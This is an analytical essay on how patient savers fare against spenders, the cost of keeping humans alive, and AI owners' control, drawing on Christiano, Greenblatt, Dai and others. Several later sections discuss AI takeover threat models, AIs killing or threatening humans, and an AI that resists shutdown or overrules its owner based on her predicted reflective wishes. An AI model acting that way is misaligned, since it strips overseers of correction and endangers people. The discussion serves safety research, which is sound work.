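If a rival's wealth grows at rate *g* and a holder who refuses some profitable method grows at *g* − *d*, then after *t* years the holder has e^(−*dt*) times the rival's wealth. If the refusal lowers growth from 5% to 4%, the original 100 becomes about 5,460 after a century, while the rival's becomes about 14,840. The holder then has 37% of the rival's wealth, the same as someone who spends 1% of their wealth each year. But a refusal may set the holder back further when growth is fast. A rule that closes off a tenth of all opportunities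 might lower growth from 5% to 4.5% in a slow economy, or from 50% to 45% in a fast one. After a century, the holder would have 61% of the rival's wealth in the slow economy and 0.7% in the fast one.

| Holder's conduct | Share of the rival's wealth after 100 years, at 5% growth | The same, at 50% growth | Share in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 1% of wealth a year | 37% | 37% | Falls to zero |
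| Spends 1 unit a year | 80% | 98% | Stays at 80% or 98% |
| Grows one point slower | 37% | 37% | Falls to zero |

Hanson's prediction that spenders dwindle to a vanishing share therefore holds for spending that scales with wealth and for lasting limits on growth. It fails when spending stays fixed as the spender gets richer, because the spender then takes a one-time loss and afterwards keeps pace.

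Patience may itself slow growth. Christiano thought that a competitor who could not reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. A reader answered that the machines with stable goals that people can build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs. If so, the patient agent's growth rate is lower by some *d*, and its loss compounds.

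### A tenth for the future

In one of Christiano's examples, humans control 99% of all resources and spend a tenth of them on the future. Suppose an AI with other goals holds the remaining 1% and saves all of it. If the humans divide their resources only once, they invest 9.9 units out of every 100, against the AI's 1. Both investments grow at the same rate, so the humans keep 91% of the total, and the AI's share rises from 1% to 9%. The humans can live on their other 89.1 units forever if they spend only the return, which is about 4.5 units a year at 5% growth.

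But "a tenth" could also mean that the humans save a tenth of each year's return and spend the rest. Their wealth would then grow at 0.5% a year and the AI's at 5%. If the humans started with 99 times as much wealth, the AI would catch up after about 102 years. If the AI's wealth grew at 50% a year and the humans' at 5%, the AI would catch up in about ten years.

In the first version, the humans have to commit to putting the tenth into a fund and never drawing on it. Trammell and Patel expected people to invest more in ways of binding themselves, and thought AI agents might find it much easier than humans do to commit to a policy. Families already use trusts that leave money to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. In the United States, the law requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. By the formula for a fixed fraction, a foundation spending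 that minimum would have 0.7% of a pure saver's wealth after a century. Trammell and Patel thought the rule would be close to meaningless under full automation, since interest rates would be so much higher than 5%. Those rates would let the foundation grow, but it would still fall behind a rival that spent nothing, because the rival would earn them too.

### The saver who never spends

All these comparisons use a rival who spends nothing, but that strategy has its own problem. If waiting another year always adds 5%, a saver who wants as much happiness as possible has no best date to start spending, because the next year is always better. A saver who follows this reasoning every year never produces any happiness. Sandberg and two colleagues, whose proposal about waiting is discussed below, called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

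The paradox disappears if growth eventually ends, as it does for Shulman's Eudaimonians when they run out of galaxies to reach. In an economy like Albrecht's, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, and a saver who discounts the future even slightly will begin to spend once the return is lower than the discount rate. A saver who does not discount at all would have to wait until the return was zero. A saver might also stop saving earlier, once no rival could take its share, but it would then give up any remaining growth.

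The risk of losing everything is another reason to stop saving. If that risk is *h* per year, the saver's expected wealth after *t* years is *W*₀e^((*g*−*h*)*t*), which shrinks if *h* is greater than *g*. At 5% growth and a 1% yearly risk, expected wealth keeps growing, but the saver has only a 0.7% chance of still owning anything after five centuries. The expected amount is enormous because the fortune would be enormous in that rare case. A utilitarian who cared only about expected happiness would go on waiting, while most people would want to have spent something by then.

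### Secure ownership

People disagree about how large *h* would be in a world of advanced AI. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that their conclusion follows by basic maths once several unstated premises are added. Humans must remain the main owners of capital and keep control of their decisions, and everyone must respect private property indefinitely, even when it consists of galaxies. He doubted all of these premises. He argued that AIs will find it hard to do business if they may not own property, but that if they may, those told to maximise returns will probably end up with nearly all of it. The AIs might also one day agree to respect each other's claims while taking whatever humans still owned.

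Mowshowitz also collected other people's reactions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, compared a human legal title to a crayon note that claims to own the sea. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, found it odd to imagine such fantastically capable machines still under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. Trammell and Patel's argument assumes stability, so these objections are about how likely that assumption is to hold. They do show how much a patient saver depends on a legal order that would have to outlast every government in history.

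Mowshowitz also questioned why anyone should mind losing a share. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing and death, even if other people owned galaxies, and he asked what one man would do with Andromeda. A utilitarian would want it because a galaxy could hold a great many happy lives. But a daughter who wants her mother to live well needs a fixed sum, and once she has it, someone else's larger fortune does not directly harm her. Mowshowitz took seriously the counter-argument that enough wealth soon becomes power. A falling share would harm the daughter if the richer party could then raise the price of her mother's care or take the house.

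### Waiting for a colder universe

The most ambitious case for saving rests on physics rather than markets. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Their argument uses Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is a constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. Even a very efficient computer has to erase some bits to correct its errors. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it will cool for some 1.4 trillion years to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule of energy could then power about 10³⁰ times as much computing as it can today. By this reckoning, a civilisation that waited long enough could get more computation from the mass of the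 Earth than it could get now by burning the whole observable universe.

The final temperature also sets an end to the wait, because once the universe reaches it, waiting longer brings no further gain. Sandberg and colleagues thought practical limits on computers might make it sensible to start much earlier, after about 270 billion years. They added that a civilisation able to pause its own minds would experience the wait as an instant, so even a somewhat impatient one might choose to wait.

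Sandberg and colleagues expected a sleeping civilisation to expand first, then leave machines to guard its territory and stop younger civilisations from launching probes. The resources it saved would have to be extremely safe. A gain of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years is an average growth rate of about 5 parts in 100 billion a year, so by the rule for danger, a greater yearly risk of losing those resources would cancel the expected gain.

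Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the gain from waiting does not exist under present conditions. Sandberg confirmed that their summary of his argument was fair. They argued that the hypothesis wrongly assumes a computer must dump its disorder into the cold background of space. The universe is full of things that are not in balance, such as hot objects near cold ones, and each can absorb disorder until the difference is gone. One bit of order is enough to erase one bit of error at any temperature. On his blog, in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson asked whether a charged battery or a tank of petrol will yield more computing steps if its owner leaves it alone. He and his co-authors concluded that it will not, so a civilisation can use its order today without losing anything.

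Bennett and colleagues agreed that a civilisation would gain by waiting if it had used up every difference within its own store of matter, leaving only the one between that store and the cooling sky. A greedy civilisation that exploits this difference immediately gets almost nothing after the first round, while a patient one that waits for the final temperature, *T*, gets an amount proportional to 1/*T*, as Sandberg and colleagues had claimed. Even then, a civilisation with spare matter could build a large box, trap some of the background radiation inside it and use that as a new cold store. It would have no reason to sleep until it had taken control of all the matter it could reach. Bennett and colleagues noted that the cooling sky is therefore one more reason to take as much of the universe as possible, including its inert parts. They cautioned that their model was crude, and that a more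 realistic treatment of radiation might undermine both sides' conclusions.

If they are right, the gain from putting off happy lives comes from the race. Once the expansion is over, there is nothing to gain from further delay until the stores are exhausted, and even a slight risk of loss is a reason to begin those lives. A civilisation would not have to use every star in the meantime. Bennett and colleagues suggested that one might hope it would keep a few stars and supernovae as a grand work of public art, which would take only a small fraction of its resources.

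## Keeping people who are alive now alive and well

Waiting can make a saver richer, but the extra wealth can't help people who die in the meantime. A principal, meaning a person or group on whose behalf an AI acts, might tell the AI to keep the eight billion people now living safe and well. INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations figures from France's institute for demographic studies, gives a world population of 8.30 billion in 2026 and 7.7 deaths a year for every thousand people, or about 64 million deaths a year. A fortune growing at 5% a year takes 14 years to double. If death rates stay the same, about 900 million people will die in that time.

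Money could save many of them, though not all. Life expectancy is 80 years in Northern America and 64 in Africa. About 26 of every thousand babies worldwide die before their first birthday, compared with fewer than 5 in Northern America. If the whole world had the Northern American rate, some 2.8 million fewer babies would die each year, or about 40 million over the 14 years.

Waiting is sometimes right even for a principal who wants to keep people who are alive now alive and well. A healthy 20-year-old may gain more from an excellent medicine in thirty years than from a poor one today. But about one person in ten is 65 or older, and few of them will live another thirty years.

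### Making people happy and making happy people

Whether happy people in the future could make up for these deaths is a question in population ethics, the part of philosophy that deals with how many people there should be and how well they should live. Jan Narveson summed up one answer by saying that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. This is a *person-affecting view*, on which an act can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. According to *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Narveson was the first to formulate, in 1967, the *procreation asymmetry*, which holds that we have a reason not to create a person whose life would be miserable, but no reason to create a person just because their life would be happy.

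The asymmetry is hard to defend because it looks inconsistent. If the misery in a possible life counts against creating it, the happiness in another should apparently count in favour. Johann Frick has given the best-known defence, in a Harvard dissertation (Frick (2014), *Making people happy, not making happy people*) and a later paper (Frick (2020), *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*). He thinks it is a mistake to treat well-being as something to promote as much as possible. On his account, our reasons to give people well-being depend on those people existing. Similarly, someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them.

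The central principle is roughly that we have a reason to make sure that if a person lives, their life goes well. Creating a happy person or creating nobody satisfies it, while creating a miserable person violates it. Once a person exists, the only way to satisfy it is to help their life go well. The principle has to cover everyone who ever lives, because an AI that applied it only to people currently alive could satisfy it by painlessly killing the unhappy.

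This means the principal cannot make up for present neglect with any amount of later spending. A galaxy full of happy people would satisfy the principle no better than an empty one, and neither would help someone who had died. Frick's view also makes it hard to limit the order to the eight billion people now alive, since a baby born next year will have the same claim as everyone else.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the defence works. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, found it more plausible than earlier attempts, but had reservations. *Against conditional beneficence* argues that three conceptual errors undermine it, including Frick's use of the key term "state-regarding reasons" in two senses. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends the more permissive view that the happiness in a possible life can justify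 creating it, although nobody is obliged to. A principal who agreed with Pummer could fill galaxies with happy people later, but would have no duty to.

On the opposing view, people are replaceable in principle. For a total utilitarian, nothing is lost if one person dies painlessly and an equally happy person takes their place, because the sum of happiness stays the same. Total utilitarians usually add that real deaths also bring grief and fear and cut short other people's plans, so a replacement would have to make up for those losses. They can object to their opponents that if nobody has a reason to create happy people, it is unclear what would be lost if everyone alive agreed to have no children and humanity died out. Their opponents can object that replaceability seems to imply that killing a happy person would be an improvement whenever someone slightly happier took their place.

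A principal who thinks people are replaceable can weigh the 64 million deaths that occur each year it waits against the happier or more numerous lives that waiting will make possible. A principal with a person-affecting view cannot offset the deaths this way, so it has to start spending resources on keeping people alive and well now.

### What upkeep would take

A human body needs about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* This is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The page is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. But people also use energy to heat homes, make steel and drive, and in total they use around 20 terawatts, 25 times what their bodies need. Farming takes up about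 a third of the world's land. If everyone lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, they would occupy about 5% of the world's land.

The cost in money depends on what "well" means. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026 puts this year's world output at $222.8 trillion, adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. Giving everyone $3 a day, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would take $9.1 trillion a year, or 4% of that output. Giving everyone $30 a day, closer to the poverty lines of rich countries, would take $91 trillion, or 41%. Most people now live on their own or their family's wages, so the principal would only have to make up the difference. If machines ended wages, as Trammell and Patel expect, the principal might have to pay for nearly everyone.

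A fund can pay a fixed yearly bill indefinitely if it equals the bill divided by the growth rate. The principal could use the growth rate of the world economy as a low estimate. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the IMF expects 3.1% this year and 3.4% next. A careful saver should do better than that, because the world consumes most of what it produces. The table assumes the principal starts with $1,000 trillion, roughly the value of everything people now own.

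| Growth a year | Fund for $3 a day each | Share of the principal's wealth | Fund for $30 a day each | Share of the principal's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | $293 trillion | 29% | $2,930 trillion | More than all of it |
| 5% | $182 trillion | 18% | $1,820 trillion | More than all of it |
| 50% | $18 trillion | 1.8% | $182 trillion | 18% |

A principal with $1,000 trillion can pay everyone $30 a day only if growth is above about 9% a year. A principal with $100 trillion, still more than any government or company has, needs the same growth rate to pay everyone $3 a day. At 50% growth, the poorer principal would have to set aside 18% of their wealth for the $3 standard, and the richer one 1.8%. Upkeep could therefore ruin a principal who took it on early, in a slow economy, but be a minor expense for one who was already rich when growth took off.

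Limiting the order to people now alive would save little. If payments stopped after 75 years, the fund at 5% growth would be only about 2% smaller, because payments that far off require very little money today. For the same reason, a cure for ageing would hardly add to the cost, as long as the yearly cost per person stayed the same. Births would add more. The world's population is growing by about 0.8% a year, and if the bill grew at the same rate, the fund for $3 a day at 5% growth would rise from $182 trillion to $218 trillion.

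The cost would increase most under a relative standard of well-being. If the principal thinks that people live well only when they share in rising prosperity, the cost rises with the principal's income and no fund can cover it. By the time a pure saver's wealth had grown a millionfold, a principal who spent 4% of income on people for ever would have 57% as much wealth as the saver, and one who spent 41% would have about 0.4% as much.

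### What a month's delay costs

A powerful AI could soon have far more than $1,000 trillion, so several writers have estimated what share of all the resources it could ever reach would be used to keep people alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt imagined that AIs with goals of their own had seized effectively all power. Without any reason to spare people, they would kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans. Greenblatt guessed that sparing people would mainly delay this expansion, by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thought that keeping people as uploads, which are scans of their brains running as computer programs, might use only a trillionth.

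The figure for delay agrees with the physics of settling space. Sandberg put the limit of reach at 15 billion light-years. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light-year, which shrinks the reachable volume by about two parts in ten billion. If that volume holds about 4 billion galaxies, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates, a year's delay loses a little less than one galaxy and a month's delay less than a tenth of one.

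But a tenth of a galaxy is a lot of stars. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI with a slight preference for people need not spend even a tiny share of its resources on them. Similarly, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Another commenter, on Greenblatt's post, suggested that an AI might slow its expansion to spare people if it lost one point for each person it killed and gained 1,000 points for each star it used. But for this AI, killing all of humanity would cancel out the points from only about 8 million stars. If there are 10²² stars within reach, as Sandberg estimated, a month's delay loses about 170 billion of them, so the AI would wait only about two minutes to spare everyone.

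A total utilitarian who thinks people are replaceable has the same problem. If each star could support even one happy life and nothing else counted, a month would be worth more than everyone now alive. Another commenter, following this reasoning, estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for a second could instead be used to do as much computing as all of today's computers would do in about 3 billion years. Someone replied that they would then have to conclude that, on reflection, they preferred a universe without biological humans, which seemed to them heretical but perhaps not wrong.

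Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the holder gives up a billionth of their resources however much that billionth could buy. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics thought this was a human habit that a much more capable mind was unlikely to share. The principal can avoid this dispute by wording the order carefully. An AI that had to protect people before it pursued anything else would accept the delay, while one that put a fixed value on each life might not.

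Greenblatt's harder question was whether AIs with their own goals would care about people at all. He guessed at first that about half of all people would die if such AIs took over, with a 25% chance that nobody survived. He later became slightly more pessimistic, and estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. A reader who found his argument reasonable still put the chance that they would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point with a pile of forty-one stones. You could easily keep such a pile in your house, but you don't because you have no reason to.

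These estimates also assume that the AIs have no rivals. Greenblatt noted that a slight concern for people might not be enough if several AIs were in an industrial race and could not agree to slow down. In Shulman's race between galaxies, where luck shifts each arrival by about a year, a month's delay would lower the chance of arriving first from 50% to about 48%. A month's delay could matter more on Earth. If wealth grows at 50% a year, a principal who starts a month late is 4% behind. If industry doubled every month, as it might in a very fast takeoff, the principal would have half as much as the rival and might lose everything before either side reached space.

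### Hostages and targets

Upkeep is enough to keep people alive only if nobody is trying to kill them. Christiano noted in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that an agent indifferent to people can threaten them with plague, or threaten the ecosystems they depend on. Carlsmith points to the same kind of weakness with the phrase "frail biological humans". Killing people also takes far fewer resources than keeping them alive. The principal has to feed everyone every day, whereas an attacker might need only one engineered disease, or a way to poison water or destroy harvests.

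Christiano added that machines have weak points too. An AI depends on power stations, data centres and a few very complex chip factories, so early in a contest a principal might be able to threaten as much damage as the rival could. But the rival can restore an AI from a copy and rebuild the factories, and may end up no worse off, while the principal cannot bring back people who have died. A rival that still needs human workers or customers also has a reason to avoid causing a plague, but that reason will weaken as machines take over more jobs.

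A rival might attack people even if it had no interest in extortion. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, and that killing nearly everyone would make the rest of its plans much simpler. Greenblatt was less sure, because coups are often surprisingly bloodless and mass killing might provoke a stronger response than quietly gathering power. He still guessed that, even if industrial expansion didn't wipe people out, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of them on average. He also thought that a very small concern for people could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, but probably not the deaths that helped an AI to take power. By this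 reasoning, providing for people is much easier than keeping them safe in a fight.

A saver can tolerate some risk because growth makes up for it, but the number of people now alive does not grow, so nothing offsets the risk to them. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills them all is 1%, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 37%, and if the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance is 90%. Extra wealth helps only if the principal can use it to lower the risk.

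The cost of exposure to threats is also harder to limit than the cost of upkeep. Upkeep depends on the cost of food and housing, but a blackmailer can demand whatever the principal would give up to save people. In the most favourable case in the table, the principal sets aside 1.8% of their wealth. If the principal gave up a fifth of their wealth to stop a rival from releasing a plague, that payment would be eleven times as large. If a rival then demanded 5% of the principal's wealth every year, the principal would fall behind as fast as a charitable foundation that spends the legal minimum.

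The principal could instead make the AI unable to give in to threats, so that a rival would gain nothing by making them. But the rival would have to believe this, and people could die before it did. The commitment would also not stop a rival that simply wanted people out of the way.

Defence therefore costs money too, and no one knows how much. Suppose, for illustration, that protecting a person from engineered disease and other attacks cost $30 a day, on top of $3 a day for food and shelter. At 50% growth, this would raise the share that the richer principal sets aside from 1.8% to 20%. In a contest between powerful AIs, I expect exposure to attack to be a greater disadvantage than upkeep, because upkeep takes a shrinking share of a growing fortune, while a rival's weapons are likely to improve as it gets richer.

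Uploading people could lower both costs, since a program needs little energy and copies of it can be kept in many places. But many people might not count being uploaded as staying alive. Greenblatt counted scanning people without their consent as killing them, unless they would be content with it on reflection. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought most people might well accept uploading once they understood the situation, and that an AI could reasonably decide it knew better than they did what they would want after thinking for a month. A principal who ordered an AI to keep people alive and well would have to say in advance whether the AI may make that judgement on people's behalf.

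## An AI that must keep asking its owner what to do

An owner who doesn't want to define a good life in advance could order an AI to gather resources, keep them safe, and later do whatever she decides. This value seems fully deferrable because it sets no date and leaves open what the resources are for, so the AI could compete just as a paperclip maximizer would. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, however, it depends on its owner to learn its goal. If she dies before deciding, the AI may hold a galaxy without knowing what to do with it, and if a rival manipulates her, it will use the galaxy for the rival's purposes.

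### Two reasons to protect an owner

In his essay on strategy-stealing, Christiano contrasted "humans as repository of values" with "humans as an object of preferences". An owner is a repository if the AI has to consult her mind to find out what to do. She is an object of preferences if she, or somebody else, wants her to live and do well. Suppose that only one clerk knows the combination to a bank's safe. The bank has a reason to protect her even if it doesn't care about her. Once she writes the combination down, the bank loses that reason, but her children still have their own reason to protect her.

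Christiano remarked that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of human values only if the AI has access to that human. Without its owner, the AI would need a record of everything she might have decided, and nobody knows how to write one. An agent with this goal therefore depends on its owner, a disadvantage that a paperclip maximizer doesn't have.

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on Christiano's essay, sorted its list of ways strategy-stealing might fail by their cause. He listed the owner's physical fragility and her openness to persuasion under two causes. The first is that influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others, since some values need humans who survive throughout to say what the resources are for. The second is that humans want things besides influence, such as staying alive and keeping in touch with the world without going insane. The first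 problem ends when the owner has made her decisions and the AI has recorded them, but the second lasts for as long as she lives.

An owner can also make her AI less dependent on her by leaving decisions to later generations. Christiano imagined a 16th-century noble who believes that later generations will be wiser and should get what they want. That noble only has to wait and make sure that civilisation does nothing rash in the meantime. An AI with such an owner could consult whoever was alive, so no single death would leave it without instructions. But the noble would have to accept whatever those later people came to want, even if a rival had persuaded them to want it.

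### Changing the owner's mind

Christiano wrote that if an AI defines its goal as "whatever Paul wants", an enemy can redirect the AI by changing what Paul wants, without having to kill him. The more resources the AI gathers, the more others stand to gain by changing what its owner wants. Nobody can do this to a paperclip maximizer, because it has no owner to consult.

Christiano also worried that it might be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to values that are subtle and hard to state. People with the simple ideology could then gain influence by persuasion in a way their rivals could not copy. He thought this mattered more than the danger to a single owner, because it could happen before powerful AI exists. He was willing to accept some changes of mind, since his own views came partly from arguments and pressures he hadn't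 chosen. But if a brute-force search found an argument that convinced someone to maximise complexity, he would not conclude that the person's new goal was probably fine.

Machines may become good at this kind of persuasion. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure both persuasion and vigilance in large language models. Nobody knows how often a careful owner would give way, but even a low rate would matter over a long period of reflection. If a manipulator had a 1% chance of success each year, the owner would have a 74% chance of keeping her own opinions for thirty years.

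### Four ways to protect the owner

The simplest defence is isolation, and Christiano suggested that an owner could stop talking to people except in extremely controlled settings. He thought people might be fairly happy to hide from physical dangers but would lose much more by cutting off contact with other humans.

Now suppose that the owner also wants to live among her friends. A manipulator could reach her through any of them. If each of twenty friends gave a manipulator a separate 0.1% chance of succeeding each year, her chance of going thirty years without being manipulated would be about 55%. Her AI could bring the friends inside the wall too, but they have friends of their own, and at some point the wall has to separate someone from their friends. Isolation may also damage the mind it is supposed to protect. People find out what they want partly by talking to others, and Christiano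 counted contact with others among the things that keep people sane.

Freezing the owner would prevent anyone from persuading her. Christiano mentioned the possibility of freezing some humans and reviving them when the AI needs their decision. He thought it would work, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary, and he considered such a world very unlikely. The owner would still need coolant and guards, and while she was frozen the AI would have to put off every question that depended on her, or guess. The risk of losing her would also add up over time. At 0.1% a year, she would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

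If she were frozen alone, she would wake among strangers. If all her friends agreed to be frozen too, they could resume their conversation afterward, so a wish to live among these particular people can wait, provided they all survive. A wish to be there while a friend's children grow up can wait only if they are frozen too, and a parent who agreed to that would be risking the children's safety for the sake of an AI's instructions.

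The owner could instead write her goal down now. The AI would no longer need to consult her, and a rival would gain nothing by persuading her afterwards. In competition the AI would resemble Shulman's Eudaimonians, whose goal fits into a tiny part of a probe. But she would give up the flexibility that Christiano thought essential. A mistake in the text would be permanent, and the words might not fit the world in which the AI later applied them. Christiano thought that estimating a person's values and then optimising the estimate would be much worse than trying to do what the person wants. He wrote that a natural way to do what the person wants is to get into a good position to influence the world and ask later.

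A written goal lets the owner with friends talk to anyone she likes, since nothing she says will change the AI's orders. If the goal tells the AI to keep her and her friends safe, a rival can still threaten them but cannot use them to redirect the AI. However, if her friends show her that the goal was wrong, she cannot correct it.

The last option is for the AI to predict what she would decide if she had time to think. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, sketched a gradual version. A person judges only the next 24 hours, and on that basis chooses whom to trust with the following decision. By default, she chooses herself a day later. That person chooses the next, and so on, until someone far along the chain understands enough to judge the distant future. The AI tries to predict where the chain would end. Each person makes a judgement they can manage, and ideally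 none of them would notice anything unusual about their situation.

To predict what the owner would decide, the AI must also predict what her friends would say to her, which depends in turn on the people who influence them. If it makes the prediction once, from the owner as she is today, her friends' later influence on her doesn't threaten the plan, just as it wouldn't threaten a written goal. If it keeps revising the prediction as she changes, it can learn from her, but anyone who changes her can also change the prediction.

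ARC was cautious about leaving people out altogether. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a discussion of its work on getting AI systems to report what they know, a reader worried that some people truly want to hurt others to get ahead and might use an AI to lock in those wishes. ARC replied that AI should give people time, space and safety to work out what they want, and meanwhile keep options open. People should decide when and how AI takes part in that process, and should not have to accept its effects on their values just to stay competitive. ARC also described every proposal so far for replacing ordinary moral deliberation as really bad.

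### Dai's objection about mistakes

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and decision theory, argued to Christiano that a corrigible AI that defers to its owner's mistakes will do much worse than one that understands her real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, and worst of all if rivals can exploit those mistakes.

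He compared her situation to a game of chess against a superhuman program. She can see that her opponent is getting a better position, but this doesn't help her. She could do better only by letting a program of her own choose every move to win, ignoring her ideas about how to play. In a contest for resources, the owner might likewise fail to see the value of a strategic location, or of a technology that takes decades to develop. If her AI relied on her for such judgements, it would lose to an AI that made them for itself.

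Christiano replied that he had less detailed instructions in mind. The owner would ask the AI to make her money and keep her in control of the resulting company and its profits, rather than tell it to start a car company. The AI would work out how. He thought that even an AI that understood nothing about its owner should do no worse than one that looked for whatever was useful for many different long-term goals. If she expected her rivals' resources to turn out more useful than her own, the AI would serve her better by gathering what they gathered.

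Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing described much humbler systems, such as an AI that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday. Christiano said that those were steps in training, and that the finished AI would learn from an even smarter one, whose estimates of what resources are worth would reflect everything the rivals knew. He added that he used "an owner's preferences" to mean what she would want on reflection, which may differ from what she says.

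That explanation makes the AI more competitive, but it weakens the owner's control. As Dai understood it, corrigibility was originally meant to ensure that somebody could always shut the AI off by pressing a button. Christiano's version would resist being shut off if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would want it to keep running on reflection. Another reader similarly argued that people change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that does what its owner would want on reflection will often displease her now. Christiano expected a well-informed AI to be right on average when it overruled her. He allowed that it might still be wise, as a precaution, to make AIs accept correction in every case, even if people wouldn't want that on reflection.

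The more often the AI asks its owner what to do, the more control she keeps and the slower it acts. An AI that seldom asks can move as fast as its rivals, but it acts on a prediction of what she wants, which may be wrong. An owner could set different rules for different decisions, for example letting the AI buy factories on its own judgement but requiring it to consult her before it starts a war. Rivals would then have a reason to force the decisions on which it must stop and ask.

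Dai described one trick of this sort. A rival AI looks for a claim that the owner's AI cannot check with her, and that would make the rival likely to win a future war if it were true. The rival adopts a strong belief in the claim and waits for the owner's AI to do the same. It then offers a peace deal on terms that favour it. Christiano wasn't sure he had understood the example, but he answered that the owner's AI would use the same methods its rivals had used to find their plans, rather than copy their beliefs or moves. This would defeat the trick as Dai described it, though a rival could still search for other questions that the AI cannot settle without its owner.

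The site that published Christiano's essay also asked readers how likely it was that people can basically act as if the strategy-stealing assumption were true. Twenty-three volunteers answered, with estimates from 5% to 75% and a median of 28%. The question covered every way the assumption might fail, but Christiano was clearly more confident than most of the respondents.

### Decisions that cannot wait

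Dai also questioned whether an owner can safely put off her decisions while the AI gathers resources. She may have to make some of them early, meaning after little thinking rather than after little time, because of what researchers call a commitment race. If one of two bargaining parties irrevocably commits to a harsh demand, the other can only accept it or face a conflict. Each party therefore has a reason to commit first, even before working out what a fair demand would be. An AI that spends a century of computation gathering resources before asking its owner how to bargain may find that others have already committed themselves.

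Finnveden thought that what an AI computes matters more than how much it computes. An AI can design better cooling for its computers without changing its position in a bargain with a distant civilisation. Only thinking about that civilisation and how to bargain with it would use up the time. The owner could therefore put off those questions for as long as she liked, provided that the AI learned nothing relevant to them. He admitted that bargaining with other AIs on Earth might teach it something relevant. He suggested that the AI could then refuse to bargain with other worlds, and later give way to a naive successor that had learned nothing from the competition.

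This is ingenious, but it would work only against rivals who believed in the naive successor and could not profit by committing themselves first. It also doesn't help with more ordinary deadlines, such as when someone offers the owner an alliance that expires tomorrow. Dai himself raised the possibility that the fastest way to expand may involve making programs that suffer, and she would have to judge that in advance.

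Dai also worried that an AI copying a rival's methods might use up resources that its owner would later want. He set this objection aside because Christiano had described the arrangement as temporary. Owners would have to decide what they wanted, perhaps within a thousand years, before anyone used most of the universe's resources. Most galaxies would still be unused by then, but an owner who came to care about something on Earth might find it already gone.

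### Letting owners think while their AIs compete

In a later essay, Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. He used "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. It pushes people to adopt whatever ideas spread best and to hand power to whichever AI is available first, even if they would rather wait.

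Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could stop competing until they had decided what they wanted. But they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since either might otherwise gain an advantage. Christiano proposed instead that their AIs keep earning, fighting and protecting them while Alice and Bob think at their own pace. Eventually Alice and Bob could contribute so little to the contest themselves that they would lose nothing by staying out of it. Once they knew what they wanted, they could tell their AIs how to use what they had won. For the owner who wants to live among friends, this is much better than isolation or freezing, because she can spend the time with them.

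Having to ask its owner what to do need not slow an AI much in a race to settle space. Christiano imagined ten years or more of deliberation, perhaps as long as a generation, though he later said that even this might be unrealistic. He guessed that each year's delay would lose about a billionth of the value of the future, which is about five times the loss implied by Sandberg's figures. The probes also need not wait for the owner to decide, because, as Shulman had suggested, a probe could carry an order to obey messages sent after it. A message sent thirty years after launch would reach the probe's galaxy at most thirty years after the probe did, a short delay after a journey of billions of years. But the probe could not consult its owner. A question sent from the most distant galaxies within reach would never get home, so the AI there would have to predict her answer to anything she hadn't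 foreseen.

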